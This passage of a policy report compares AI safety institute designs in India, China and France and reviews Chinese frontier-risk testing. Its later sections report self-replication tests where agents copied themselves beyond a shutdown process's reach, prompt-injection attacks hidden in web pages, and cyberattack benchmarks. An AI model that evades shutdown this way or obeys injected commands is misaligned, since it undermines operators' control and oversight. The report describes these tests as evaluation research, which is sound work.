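Official statements about the institute's existence contradict one another. Lokmat Times also reported a written reply to Parliament that called the institute established, and LatestLY's *India to Host AI Impact Summit in February 2026* identifies it as Vaishnaw's reply to the Lok Sabha on 30 July 2025. New India Samachar (2026), a government magazine, included the institute in a cover story. Ease My Prep, an exam-preparation website, summarised a government release of 27 July 2026. The most recent statement came from Sudeep Shrivastava, the Mission's chief operating officer and a joint secretary at MeitY, at a conference in New Delhi. Business Standard's *India must be part of AI safety regulation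 talks* (2026) covered the speech.

| Date | Source | Wording about the institute |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | IndiaAI | "will be set up" |
| May 2025 | IndiaAI | "has been established" |
| 30 July 2025 | Vaishnaw's reply, in Lokmat Times | India "has established" it |
| 15 February 2026 | Press Information Bureau | the Guidelines recommend its "establishment", and also "adequate resources" for it |
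| 16–31 March 2026 | New India Samachar | "is working to build" safety and trust |
| 27 July 2026 | Government release, in Ease My Prep | "has been set up" |
| 29 July 2026 | Prasada's reply, in Vikaspedia | "is being established" |
| 7 October 2026 | Shrivastava's speech, in Business Standard | more projects to follow its "formal constitution" |

Taken in order, these statements would mean that the institute was finished in 2025 but unfinished in 2026, which is unlikely. Some of them deserve less weight than others.

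The magazine's account is the easiest to discount. It reported eight projects under way and others, on subjects such as watermarking and deepfakes, still under evaluation. But the government had announced the result of that evaluation the previous October, bringing the total to thirteen. The magazine was evidently reusing a passage from 2025, so its account is not evidence about March 2026. The release of 27 July 2026 is also weak evidence, because the words "has been set up" come from a study website's summary and may not match the original.

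The February 2026 note is ambiguous about whether the institute already existed. Its opening summary lists the institute with a governance group and an expert committee as new institutions that the Guidelines recommend establishing. Under the detailed recommendations, however, the government would set up the group and the expert committee but only provide resources for the institute. This implies that the committee making the recommendations thought the institute already existed and was short of resources. The note also misdates the Guidelines, placing their release at the February summit in New Delhi, three months after they were published. It therefore does not establish that India had no institute in early 2026.

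Prasada's reply and Shrivastava's remark are better evidence. They are the most recent statements, they agree with each other, and both came from people responsible for the programme, who had no obvious reason to understate the institute's progress. "Formal constitution" is the newspaper's paraphrase, but it fits what Prasada had told Parliament ten weeks earlier. An opinion article in the same month, Hindustan Times' *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026), also treated the institute as something India still lacked, though a headline is weak evidence of legal status.

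When officials called the institute "established" in 2025, they most likely meant that they had announced it and begun to act in its name. Somebody at IndiaAI wrote the call for partners, and questions about it went to a MeitY e-mail address that apparently belonged to a fellow working on the Global Partnership on AI, an international forum. Such an institute can exist as a project inside a division of a government company, without its own office or staff.

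Formally constituting a body is a further step, which in Indian government usage usually means issuing an order that names its members and gives them a task. MeitY did this in July 2025 for the committee that drafted the Guidelines. On this reading, the institute had a name, a mandate and some officials working on it from 2025, but by October 2026 it still lacked the order that would make it a distinct body. That would help explain why no cells appeared, since it is awkward to open branches of an institute before it has been formally created.

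Another possibility is that the government started again. The July 2026 press release lists the institute among the bodies that the government had "initiated" under the Guidelines, although Vaishnaw had announced it nine months before the Guidelines came out. If MeitY now regards the Guidelines as the institute's origin, the 2025 call for partners may have lapsed, and its applicants may have to apply again. This is a guess, because neither Prasada nor Shrivastava mentioned that call.

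There appears to have been no official word since October that the ministry has taken the remaining step of formally constituting the institute. MeitY has also been late with other AI work. *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (Hindustan Times, 6 December 2026) reported a delay to a paper that Vaishnaw had promised on 8 October to release within a month. An order constituting the institute could exist without an announcement, but IndiaAI publicised the institute's launch, its call for partners and both rounds of project grants, and would very likely have publicised the order too. India's institute was therefore probably still awaiting formal constitution in early December 2026.

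## Why choose a network, and under what conditions do networks work?

China and India chose networks for different reasons. China's choice reflects rivalry between institutions and the party's wish to keep its options open, while India's reflects expertise scattered across a large country and companies' dislike of regulators. Both governments may also have liked that a network is quick and cheap to launch.

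### China's reasons

Several Chinese groups had bid for the national role, and Singer and colleagues argue that a network spared the government from choosing among them. Making the Shanghai AI Laboratory the national institute, for example, would have disappointed Tsinghua and BAAI. Singer and the same two colleagues also wrote in AI Frontiers that a coalition let the government raise the standing of several experts at once.

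This explains why the network has eight founding members instead of one, but it explains less well why those eight were chosen. The founders left out the municipal institutes in Beijing and Shanghai and put the network's address at Tsinghua, so they still favored some institutions over others, though nobody had to announce it. Somebody also has to choose whenever a job needs a single institution, such as when one laboratory has to test a particular model.

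Singer and colleagues see a second advantage, this one for the Communist Party. Because no institution owns frontier AI policy, the party can later assign it to any ministry, or create a regulator, without demoting anybody. They infer this from the network's design, which is weaker evidence than a statement from its founders would be. Such flexibility would suit a leadership that called for oversight systems in 2024 without deciding who should run them. Foreign partners, however, cannot be sure that a body so easy to replace will still matter in a few years.

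### India's reasons

MeitY began consulting on an Indian institute in October 2024. That month Sahiba (2024), of The Dialogue, a New Delhi think tank, argued in *India's AI Safety Institute* for a hub-and-spoke institute so that many kinds of organisation could join as spokes, including start-ups, large companies, universities, civil society groups and government bodies. Sahiba also wanted a safety framework for AI use in sectors such as healthcare, finance and logistics. Partners from those sectors could help to write it.

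Language testing is the strongest reason to spread the work across a network. In July 2025 the International Network published a test of AI agents, models that plan and use tools on their own, in nine languages including Hindi and Telugu. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* does not list India as a participant. The agents were slightly safer in English on average, though not in every case. When the testers used AI models as judges, the models disagreed with human annotators in roughly a quarter of cases, usually by being too lenient. Testers therefore still need people who can read each language, and India's universities have them for more languages than any single office could.

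Commentators agreed less about the structure. Ikigai Law's *India's AI Safety Institute* (2025) describes the law firm's round table of more than 20 people from industry, government, embassies, universities and civil society. Several wanted a hub-and-spoke model with central coordination, which they thought would bring in regional and sectoral experts. Others discussed a consortium or a decentralised model. Participants also worried about shortages of data, computing power and skilled staff, and about ministries duplicating one another's work.

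Industry's fear of another regulator was also prominent. Chaudhuri found two camps in September 2024. Supporters believed an institute on India's own terms would help global cooperation, encourage other developing countries to follow, and provide testing skills the government lacked. Sceptics in industry and government asked whether it would become one more bureaucracy, and whether India was considering it only because the West wanted it to. Chaudhuri proposed a physical centre, perhaps at a leading technology university, with links to existing innovator groups. Engineers from Kenya or Germany could use cheap computing there, and regulation would stay with the ministries.

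However, fear of regulators is a reason to deny the institute legal powers, but it doesn't justify making it a network, because a single agency can also lack those powers, as Britain's does. Participants in the round table agreed that the Indian institute should not regulate but did not agree on its structure, which suggests that the two questions are separate. Their agreement deserves some caution because Ikigai Law, which chose whom to invite, advises technology companies.

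### Speed, cost and capacity

A network can start quickly. CnAISDA had a name, a website and eight members on its first day. But this speed comes from requiring very little of the members. India's plan requires much more of its partners, and the government has still not named any.

Networks are cheap for a similar reason, because the members already pay the salaries. But this also means a network adds no capacity by itself. The Paris launch, for example, gave China no additional testers or computers.

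Supporters can reply that a network gets more out of existing resources. It can stop two laboratories from building the same benchmark, or let one laboratory's engineers use another's computers. Both require somebody to divide the work, and both take up members' time, even if no budget records it. Sahiba, who supported the hub-and-spoke model, still wanted the institute to have good funding and first-rate researchers of its own.

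### Three ways to run a network

Scholars of public administration have studied this problem in other fields, such as health care and regional development. The best-known theory comes from Provan and Kenis's *Modes of Network Governance* (2008), which examines how groups of three or more legally independent organisations run themselves. They call a network effective when it achieves something its members could not normally achieve separately. By that measure, a good benchmark that CAICT would have built anyway is a success for CAICT but not for CnAISDA.

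Provan and Kenis distinguish three forms of network governance. Under shared governance, the members run the network together, through regular meetings or informal contact, and nobody represents the network as a whole. Under a lead organisation, one member takes the main decisions and handles the administration, as a hospital might in a community health network. It may pay the network's running costs itself or control outside funding. The third form has a separate administrative body whose only job is to run the network. This can be a single coordinator or an office with a director, staff and a board drawn from the members.

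Each form suits different conditions:

| Form | Trust among members | Number of members | Agreement on goals | Need for joint skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared governance | Widespread | Few | High | Low |
| Lead organisation | Sparse, centred on the lead | Moderate | Moderately low | Moderate |
| Separate administrative body | Moderate; members monitor the body | Moderate to many | Moderately high | High |

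Shared governance needs most members to trust most of the others, but a lead organisation can run a network if each member trusts the lead. A lead can also cope with weaker agreement on goals, since it can decide when the members cannot. Joint skills are the abilities the network needs as a whole, such as checking quality, raising money or settling disputes. The need for them grows when members depend on each other's work and when outsiders, such as funders, make demands on the network.

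The number of members matters because the number of links grows faster. If every member deals directly with every other, a network of *n* members has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 links. That is 28 links for eight members and 120 for 16, while a separate hub needs only one link to each member. Provan and Kenis call this growth exponential. It is quadratic, but still fast enough to support their argument that shared governance gets harder as a network grows. They suggest that shared governance works best with fewer than six to eight organisations, although a network with a lot of trust can handle more.

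Even a well-chosen form leaves managers with three tensions:

- Consulting everybody builds commitment but takes time. In shared networks, members can burn out until a few of them do most of the work.
- A network needs its members to believe in it and outsiders to take it seriously. A strong public face helps with outsiders but can leave members feeling shut out.
- Networks are attractive because they can change quickly, but partners and funders want stability.

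The evidence for this theory is patchy. In *Modes of network governance revisited* (2023), van den Oord, Kenis and colleagues found 184 articles with relevant empirical work among the 1,357 that cited the original paper. They concluded that no form is best everywhere, and that systematic evidence about which form works under which conditions is still lacking. Their conclusion carries some weight because Kenis co-wrote the original theory. Most of the studies were case studies of a network at one point in time, the largest group covered health and social work, and few came from Asia. The table is a good guide to what can go wrong, but it cannot predict whether a particular AI safety network will fail.

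### Placing the Chinese and Indian designs

On paper, CnAISDA has shared governance. It has no separate office, and no member appears to have authority over another. Its eight members put it at the upper limit that Provan and Kenis suggest for this form. In practice, Tsinghua supplies the address and many of the people, so it acts partly as a lead organisation. This is roughly what the theory predicts for a shared network whose other members are busy. The arrangement also helps in dealing with foreign organisations, since a lead organisation can lend the network its reputation. But there is no sign that Tsinghua has money to give the other members or a mandate to decide for them.

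Whether this arrangement is good enough depends on the task. The members need little from one another to host a panel in Shanghai or present a Chinese position abroad, and they probably agree on the aim. A serious test of a frontier model is harder because the laboratory with the computers, the cyber specialists and the biologists would have to rely on one another's work. Members who worry about catastrophe and members whose ministry promotes the industry would also have to agree on what to publish. The conditions in the table therefore favour CnAISDA as a diplomatic forum and count against it as a testing body.

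Provan and Kenis assume that a network has no hierarchy above it, which fits China badly. The state supervises all of CnAISDA's members, and a sufficiently senior leader could order them to cooperate. In an emergency, such an order might make up for a lack of trust or agreement. But it would come from the party or the government, and the network itself would still be unable to direct anyone.

India's hub would be a separate administrative body set up by the government. This form suits a network that could have dozens of partners and would need common methods and quality checks. Trust is less certain, because Provan and Kenis expect members to monitor the administrative body, often through a board, whereas India's hub would choose the partners, assign their work and pay them. Partners may also disagree about goals, because the call for partners was open to companies that sell AI and to universities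 that study its harms. A body like this can begin with a single coordinator, but India's hub would soon need staff able to judge its partners' work.

Provan and Kenis also expect networks to move from shared governance towards a lead organisation or a separate administrative body, and seldom back. China could fairly easily add a secretariat later. India has chosen the form that is hardest to change, so it has more reason to get the hub's powers right at the start.

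### France as a test case

France's National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) is a useful comparison, because it is a network that has taken part in actual testing. The government inaugurated it on 31 January 2025, a day or so after India's announcement. LNE (2025) lists four members:

- ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency
- Inria, the national research institute for digital science
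- LNE, the national testing laboratory
- PEReN, a centre of expertise on digital regulation at the economy ministry

Two government bodies, the General Secretariat for Defence and National Security and the Directorate General for Enterprise, lead it. Its job is to evaluate the reliability of AI models, make advanced models secure and support regulation. LNE alone had carried out more than 1,500 evaluations of AI systems before the launch, though these ranged from language processing to robotics.

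By Provan and Kenis's standards, INESIA had a good start. It has only four members, and so only six links between them. The members also knew one another already. According to Inria's *On the importance of a national AI strategy*, an interview with two of its specialists, Inria had had agreements with each of the other three for several years, and the four had worked on the subject together for more than a year before the launch. INESIA has no legal personality, so it presumably cannot hire staff or sign contracts in its own name. As in India's design, its coordinators sit outside the membership, but INESIA has two, one concerned with security and the other with business, and they could want different things.

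The best public evidence of France's testing is the International Network exercise of July 2025. In the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which Singapore led, France contributed new tasks and tools to a set of about 1,500 tasks and 1,200 tools. The French team varied the models, the instructions to the AI judges and the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are. It also added its own measures, translated the material into French and annotated the results. This technical work needed both linguists and engineers.

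The third joint testing exercise does not show that INESIA can test a frontier model for severe risks. The exercise was mainly about testing methods. The UK AISI account credits countries, not laboratories, so a single INESIA member may have done all the French work. Britain, Australia and the European Union's AI Office ran the cyber evaluations, as the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) confirms. France's absence from these is a little surprising, since INESIA includes the national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, but the participants had divided the work, and ANSSI may prefer to test privately.

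In September 2026 Inria, a member of INESIA, launched a €13.5 million research programme on evaluating the safety and reliability of AI systems, according to LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l’IA* (2026). Inria runs it as the state's programme agency for digital research, with backing from the France 2030 investment plan. The programme adds to France's capacity, and the other three INESIA members may well benefit, but the money would probably have reached Inria even if INESIA had never existed. France's experience suggests that a small network of partners who already trust one another can contribute to joint tests, so long as its members have the experts and the money.

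### An illustration: a powerful open-weight model appears

In a hypothetical case, a company releases an open-weight model, and within hours users report that it can find flaws in the software that controls water-treatment plants. The government wants to know how dangerous the model is, and testers can examine it without the developer's permission.

In a single agency like Britain's, the director decides the same day to test the model, takes engineers off other projects and pays from the agency's own budget. Staff run the model on public computers they already have access to, in a simulated network they built earlier. When they have a result, the director warns the national cyber defence authority and then decides how much to publish. The agency may have nobody who understands water plants, and finding and hiring an expert could take longer than the rest of the test.

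Under CnAISDA, the Shanghai AI Laboratory might start testing the same afternoon without asking permission. CAICT might also start, with different tools and a different limit on computing, and each would pay for its own work. Professors at Tsinghua could suggest that the two work together but could not require it. BAAI could help, though it develops AI itself and might be judging a competitor's model. If the two laboratories reached different results, nobody in the network would have the authority to decide which was right. CAICT would probably consult the industry ministry before publishing, and the Shanghai laboratory would publish under its own name or not at all. The Chinese government might have a good answer within days, but foreign institutes that asked the network might have to wait until all its members agreed on what to say.

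If India's hub worked as IndiaAI designed it, its officials would decide to test the model and choose the cells to do it. A cell at an engineering institute might run the cyber tests while another checked whether the model gave the same help in Hindi and Tamil. The hub would fund the cells through grants, so they might have to wait for approval before renting more computing power. The hub would then check the results and publish a single report, possibly after the ministry had cleared it. This could be slower than using a single agency but would cover more languages and sectors.

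In early December 2026, however, the hub had probably not yet been formally constituted and had no known cells. An official who wanted the test done would have to ask a university to do it as a favour.

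## Can China's network test frontier models?

Several members of CnAISDA test AI models, and two publish results regularly. The network itself does not appear to have tested anything. CAICT launched its safety benchmark in April 2024, ten months before the network existed, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory publishes its findings under its own name. The members' work is easy to mistake for the network's because the same people often speak for both, sometimes at the same event.

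### The Shanghai AI Laboratory's risk reports

Shanghai AI Lab has published the most detailed Chinese work on severe risks. In July 2025 it and Concordia AI released the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* to help developers manage them. The project's web page divides the risks into misuse by malicious people, loss of human control, accidents, and systemic risks that arise when institutions cannot keep up with AI.

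To judge a danger, testers consider where a model will operate, who or what poses the threat, and which of the model's abilities would make harm possible. They then set a yellow line as an early warning and a red line to mark an intolerable outcome. Developers can release a model below the yellow line with routine monitoring. Between the two lines, they need stronger safeguards and a controlled release. Above the red line, they should stop development or deployment until they have reduced the risk.

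The laboratory published its first results at the same time, in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). It tested 18 models from Chinese, American and French developers in seven areas: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, persuasion, deception, uncontrolled AI research, self-replication, and collusion between AI agents.

None of the models crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled research. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion, and a few reasoning models were in it for deception and self-replication. The laboratory could not rule out that most models were in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks, and wanted more detailed work before drawing a conclusion. It found that newer models tended to score worse on safety in cyberattacks, persuasion and collusion.

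The laboratory ran some of these tests on Inspect, the British institute's free software. In AI Frontiers, Singer, Elmgren and Guest called the work a significant step forward, but they thought Chinese evaluation as a whole was still far less developed than American and British evaluation.

In February 2026, Liu, Yu and colleagues published an update, also titled *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*. They chose 13 models available by the end of January, eight of them Chinese, and updated five of the seven areas. They did not update the biological and chemical tests, where the first report's findings had been least certain.

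The cyber results show how this testing works. Ten of the models had to attack a set of 32 simulated targets called PACEbench, which consists of:

- 17 challenges with a single machine and one known flaw
- seven with several machines, often including some that have no flaw
- five in which the agent must break into one machine to reach the next
- three in which an up-to-date firewall protects the target

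Each model had up to five attempts at each challenge, and one success counted as solving it. The total score is a weighted sum of the four groups' scores, with weights of 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2 in that order.

| Model | Single flaw | Several machines | Chained attack | Firewall | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.590 | 0.370 | 0.133 | 0.333 | 0.335 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.410 | 0.370 | 0.067 | 0.333 | 0.280 |
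| Qwen3-max | 0.350 | 0.260 | 0.133 | 0.000 | 0.190 |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | 0.350 | 0.260 | 0.067 | 0.000 | 0.170 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.410 | 0.210 | 0.067 | 0.000 | 0.166 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.470 | 0.160 | 0.067 | 0.000 | 0.161 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 0.350 | 0.050 | 0.000 | 0.333 | 0.153 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 0.290 | 0.050 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.075 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.240 | 0.050 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.063 |
| Grok-4 | 0.060 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.012 |

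Two American models led, and the best Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen3-max, scored a little over half as much as the leader. No model finished the longest chain of attacks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro got into the first machine but could not use it to reach the next.

The write-up has errors that a reader can find without rerunning the tests. Liu and colleagues write that no model got past a firewall, but their table lists one success each for three models. If the text is right, those three totals should fall by about 0.07, which would not change the order of the ten models. They also name Seed-OSS-36B as the weakest, although Kimi K2 and Grok-4 scored lower. If the seven challenges in one group are all-or-nothing, a model's score for that group must be a multiple of one-seventh, but the reported scores include 0.05 and 0.37. The team probably gave partial credit without including it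 in the formula. These errors matter more for anyone who wants to use an exact score as a threshold than for the ranking.

The results also went out of date quickly. Two months later the British institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview had taken over an entire simulated company network. The Shanghai team stopped its agents after 80 steps on the simplest challenges and 150 on the others. This may have understated their ability, since the British institute has found that longer runs can make a model look more capable. Limited computing power may partly explain the early stops. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese industry that is working around computing shortages, and safety testers need the same chips.

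In the self-replication test, an agent ran a service on a group of servers while an automatic process kept shutting down copies of it. The only lasting solution was for the agent to set itself up outside the process's reach. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without its extended thinking mode, did so in 70 per cent of runs, and DeepSeek-V3 did so in 50 per cent. Mistral Small 3.1 copied itself in every run, but always where the process was removing copies.

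However, the agents had instructions to keep the service available, so copying themselves was a reasonable way to do the job. The test shows that some models can replicate when a task calls for it and will do so without asking, but it is poor evidence that they want to survive. All 18 models came from the 2025 report, so the test did not cover the newer ones.

Another experiment used OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent that stores its basic instructions in a file it can edit. Liu and colleagues let agents use Moltbook, an online community for AI agents, where some rewrote their own instructions. The team then tried 30 attacks that hid malicious commands in web pages. Four models using one agent's rewritten file all resisted the attacks at least as well as before. The attack success rate against Alibaba's Qwen3-32B fell from 53 to 33 per cent, but two of the other models resisted only one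 more attack than before. Liu and colleagues suspect that people had influenced the forum, which contained an unusual amount of discussion about safety, so the result may not hold elsewhere.

Despite these weaknesses, the two reports are closer to the British institute's published tests than anything else from a CnAISDA member. The laboratory assessed the same risks again within seven months, included foreign models and named the models with their scores. It also offers its testing tools to others.

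### CAICT's safety tests

CAICT tests for more ordinary product risks and reveals less about who failed. It runs its AI Safety Benchmark with the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, which helps recruit companies. The benchmark's first version covered ethics, data security and harmful content, along with a few questions about whether a model sought power or was hostile to humanity.

CAICT's published test results narrowed in 2025. Jeffrey Ding, an American political scientist who translates Chinese writing on AI, found in ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* that the first update of 2025 covered only hallucination, in which a model states falsehoods as facts. CAICT reported later that year that all 15 models it tested had hallucination rates above 10 per cent.

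Ding later corrected his impression that CAICT had tested little else. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) describes CAICT's July 2025 test of how safely 15 models handled programming tasks. Nine were from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. CAICT rated the risk "controllable" for one model, low for three, medium for nine and high for two. It anonymises most of its results, so a company choosing a programming tool could not easily tell which models to avoid.

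CAICT also reported that one Chinese reasoning model, released in 2025, produced 200 per cent more harmful content when testers tried to provoke it. That is three times as much, but the figure is hard to interpret without knowing the starting rate. A rise from 1 to 3 per cent would be much less worrying than one from 20 to 60.

According to SESEC's *China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance 16th Plenary Meeting in 2026* (2026), the alliance presented version 2.0 of the benchmark on 3 February 2026, and CAICT released it a week later. Concordia AI says the new version adds tests for agents, tests for particular industries such as energy and finance, and a "frontier safety" category that covers deception, loss of control, self-awareness and dangerous misuse.

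CAICT's new benchmark includes a frontier category, but there still appear to be no published scores for it. CAICT's first results of 2026 were about agents that run on users' own devices. These agents seldom produced harmful content but often failed to refuse malicious tasks. Concordia AI noted that CAICT's test plans for the first half of the year covered only part of the benchmark, and it was unclear when the rest would follow.

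The testing is also limited because companies choose whether to take part. In March 2026 CAICT invited Chinese companies to register their models for testing in June and July, with certificates for those assessed. A company that expects a bad result can stay away. Voluntary testing is reasonable for a certification scheme, but a safety institute needs to examine the models that worry it most.

### Other testers and the maturity model

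The other founding members have published less on frontier risk. In July 2026 Andrew Yao described the Tsinghua team's progress on safety benchmarks and on automating frontier evaluations, according to the Institute for AI International Governance, whose account of the meeting includes no scores. Peking University researchers found that a short question about the distance between two paths in a tree could make DeepSeek's R1 reason without stopping, which is useful but much narrower than a general risk assessment. BAAI does not appear to have published anything comparable to the Shanghai reports recently.

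At the same meeting, Xu Jia, a researcher at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, presented the Safety Capability Maturity Model. The institute's account does not describe its levels or criteria. Maturity models in other fields usually grade how well an organisation does something, from improvised work to measured and continually improved processes. If this one works the same way, it could show whether a developer has a good safety process, but not whether a particular model can help someone attack a power station.

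The maturity model might still affect what companies do. In April 2026 TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, listed assessments of AI security maturity among its priorities for the year. Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai laboratory, chairs the committee's AI safety working group. His laboratory's model is therefore well placed to influence a standard, although no public document confirms that the committee plans to use it.

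Outside the network, the city of Beijing's institute, Beijing-AISI, has built its own test of severe risks. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, February 2026) presents the test and lists 21 authors, 20 of them affiliated with the institute. Beijing Normal University, one of the institute's partners, says that the city's economy and information technology bureau supervises the institute. Its other partners include Tsinghua, Peking University, CAICT and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and several of the paper's authors also work at CASIA, so the institute draws on many of the same organisations as CnAISDA.

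Concordia AI, an independent social enterprise also outside the national network, runs a platform that monitors risks from frontier models. In August 2026 it reported that its risk indices had risen several-fold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. Its first-quarter report had found that protection against misuse was improving but safety against loss of control was not. The national network was not publishing regular updates like these in 2026.

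### How testers get access

Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Chinese testers can therefore download a model, run it on their own machines and remove its safeguards by training it further, without asking anybody. British testers lack this advantage with most leading American models. Thirteen of the 18 models in the first Shanghai report had open weights, as did seven of the 13 in the second.

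The disadvantage of testing an open model after its release is that the results come too late to influence the release decision, which matters most if the model is dangerous. Once an outsider can download the model, so can everyone else, and the developer cannot take it back. Testing can still warn companies about attacks to prepare for.

Closed models are harder to study. The Shanghai team probably used GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a paying customer would, with the developers' safeguards on. A low score could therefore mean that a model refused to attack, not that it lacked the skill. Refusals would make it easier to explain why Grok-4 scored 0.012, well below a much smaller open model. Liu and colleagues left the best closed models out of the OpenClaw experiment, citing practical constraints.

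The supply of open models may also shrink. In DigiChina's *Forum* comments on the July 2026 World AI Conference, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China gave two reasons some observers expect this. Training is increasingly expensive, so developers need revenue, and releasing powerful models carries more risk. She added that a sudden change is unlikely because Xi Jinping's speech at the conference reaffirmed support for open source.

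Some companies are already more cautious. Concordia AI reported in September 2026 that Zhipu, now known as Z.AI, had released GLM-5.3 in stages. Two months later, five researchers from Concordia AI and three from Z.AI published *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a guide to managing the risks of open models. CnAISDA was not a partner on the guide. If more companies delay publishing their weights, outside testers will need an invitation to test their models.

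Two law scholars at Tongji University in Shanghai have proposed a permanent centre where industry, safety experts and regulators would assess the risks of open-source models. They wrote that China lacked adequate ways to assess these risks or track how such models spread, according to a summary in Concordia AI's newsletter in April 2026. The proposal came a year after CnAISDA's launch, which suggests they did not think the network was already doing this work.

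### What companies must do before release

The Cyberspace Administration, which does not belong to the network, has the strongest access to unreleased models. Under rules from July 2023, anyone who offers a chatbot or image generator to the public must first register it. Concordia AI's *2024 in Review* (2025) describes a process that resembles licensing:

1. The developer assesses the model with a bank of test questions about the risks on TC260's list.
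2. It gives regulators access to the model before launch so that they can check its performance.
3. The provincial office and then the national one must approve the registration.

Developers had registered 302 systems in this way by the end of 2024, 238 of them in that year. That is far more models than any safety institute has examined before release, so Chinese regulators evidently know how to get access to models and test them at scale.

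But they use that access mainly to check content. The list covers material that violates "core socialist values", discrimination and commercial offences, among other things. The TC260 document behind it also mentions long-term risks such as deception, self-replication and misuse for cyberattacks, but gives them much less weight. A chatbot that answers every political question acceptably could still be very good at finding flaws in software.

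The registration trigger also fits frontier risk poorly. A developer has to register when it offers a service to the public, but the danger from an open model can begin when the developer publishes its weights, even if it never offers a chatbot.

China's rules on testing for dangerous capabilities remain weak. The revised Cybersecurity Law added a clause on AI but no new legal requirements, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*. The main new rule to take effect in 2026 covers AI companions, not dangerous capabilities. Five agencies issued it in April, and it took effect on 15 July, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026). Zhang Linghan, a law professor who has influenced Chinese AI policy, said in an interview that Ding summarised in March that China's rules do not require regular red-teaming, in which testers act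 as attackers. She said oversight of frontier AI depends mainly on researchers behaving ethically and reporting to the government in time.

TC260's guidance goes further than the law. The second version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September 2025, called for an AI safety assessment system. Carnegie Endowment (2025) found this especially notable, but warned that the science of measuring AI was immature in China and elsewhere. A third version followed in September 2026, the same month the Cyberspace Administration drew attention to loss of control and to the use of AI in biology.

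Schaefer expects more testing of models' abilities before release and stricter limits on what Chinese companies can publish. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group, writing in the same collection, was more cautious. She thought Beijing had changed its view of safety as Chinese models approached the frontier, but still placed only modest requirements on the models themselves. No rule from 2026 appears to require Chinese developers to test a model for dangerous capabilities before releasing it.

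If the government wanted such a rule, it might be simplest to add dangerous capabilities to the existing registration process. The Cyberspace Administration already sees models before launch, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT know something about testing for severe risks. But CnAISDA would not make the decision, and several powerful bodies would have an interest in it. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that no single US institution is clearly responsible for model evaluation or release decisions. It finds a similar problem in China, where it lists eight bodies with a stake, from the Cyberspace Administration to the armed forces.

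### What companies have promised

In December 2024, 17 companies signed the alliance's commitments. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about their models and advance research on frontier safety. The alliance's members include the main Chinese developers, so CAICT could have used these promises to get the access that the law does not provide.

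CnAISDA adopted the commitments in July 2025, when it organised a session on development and safety at the World AI Conference. The Chinese security news site Secrss (2025) reports that CAICT led the release of a revised version there with Tsinghua, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CCID. The revised version was the network's most concrete output since its launch. It added a seventh commitment, which asked signatories to take part in international discussions on safety.

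The revision made the commitment on frontier safety broader and, in one respect, vaguer. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) noted that this commitment, the sixth, now covered preventing risks "in frontier fields" and assessing misuse in high-risk settings. But it no longer mentioned agents or robots, and it did not define those risks. Companies could do very different amounts of work and still satisfy it.

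It is not entirely clear who signed the new version. Singer and colleagues wrote in AI Frontiers that DeepSeek was conspicuously absent from the second round. Concordia AI found a website that listed five companies (Honor, Sangfor, Vivo, Qi An-Xin and ZTE) as joining the original 17, which included DeepSeek. The site may have carried over the names from 2024, or DeepSeek may have remained bound by the first version without endorsing the second. Either way, DeepSeek does not seem to have publicly renewed its promise, which is significant because it is one of China's best-known developers of open models.

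Outsiders have little evidence of whether companies are keeping their commitments. CAICT published 43 common practices for carrying them out, but Concordia AI found these fairly generic and learned little from them about any single company. In July 2025 CAICT said it would work with signatories on disclosure and on verifying their claims through tests. No published results compare a named company's promises with its behaviour.

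Companies that signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024 had until the Paris summit in February 2025 to act on them. In October 2025 Singer and colleagues wrote that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled them and that other signatories had complied unevenly. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the American evaluation organisation METR, lists 12 developers that had published policies for managing severe risks, none of them Chinese.

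Z.AI, which signed the Seoul commitments, has since come closer to meeting them by helping to write a guide to open models. The guide appeared 21 months after the Paris deadline, and contributing to it does not by itself bind the company to follow it. Still, the guide is better evidence of effort than another signature. Thirteen Chinese companies signed commitments on the safety of AI agents in February 2026, before anyone had publicly shown how well the first set had worked.

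Verification is difficult in other countries too. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, published in November 2026 and co-led by Beijing-AISI's Zeng Yi, assessed how prepared 24 countries were to manage frontier risks. Most had suitable institutions but were weaker at evaluation and at checking compliance. Fewer than 30 per cent had stable arrangements for sharing reports of incidents and near misses. The contributors included Xue Lan and Wei Kai, who are both associated with CnAISDA.

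### Does the network itself test?

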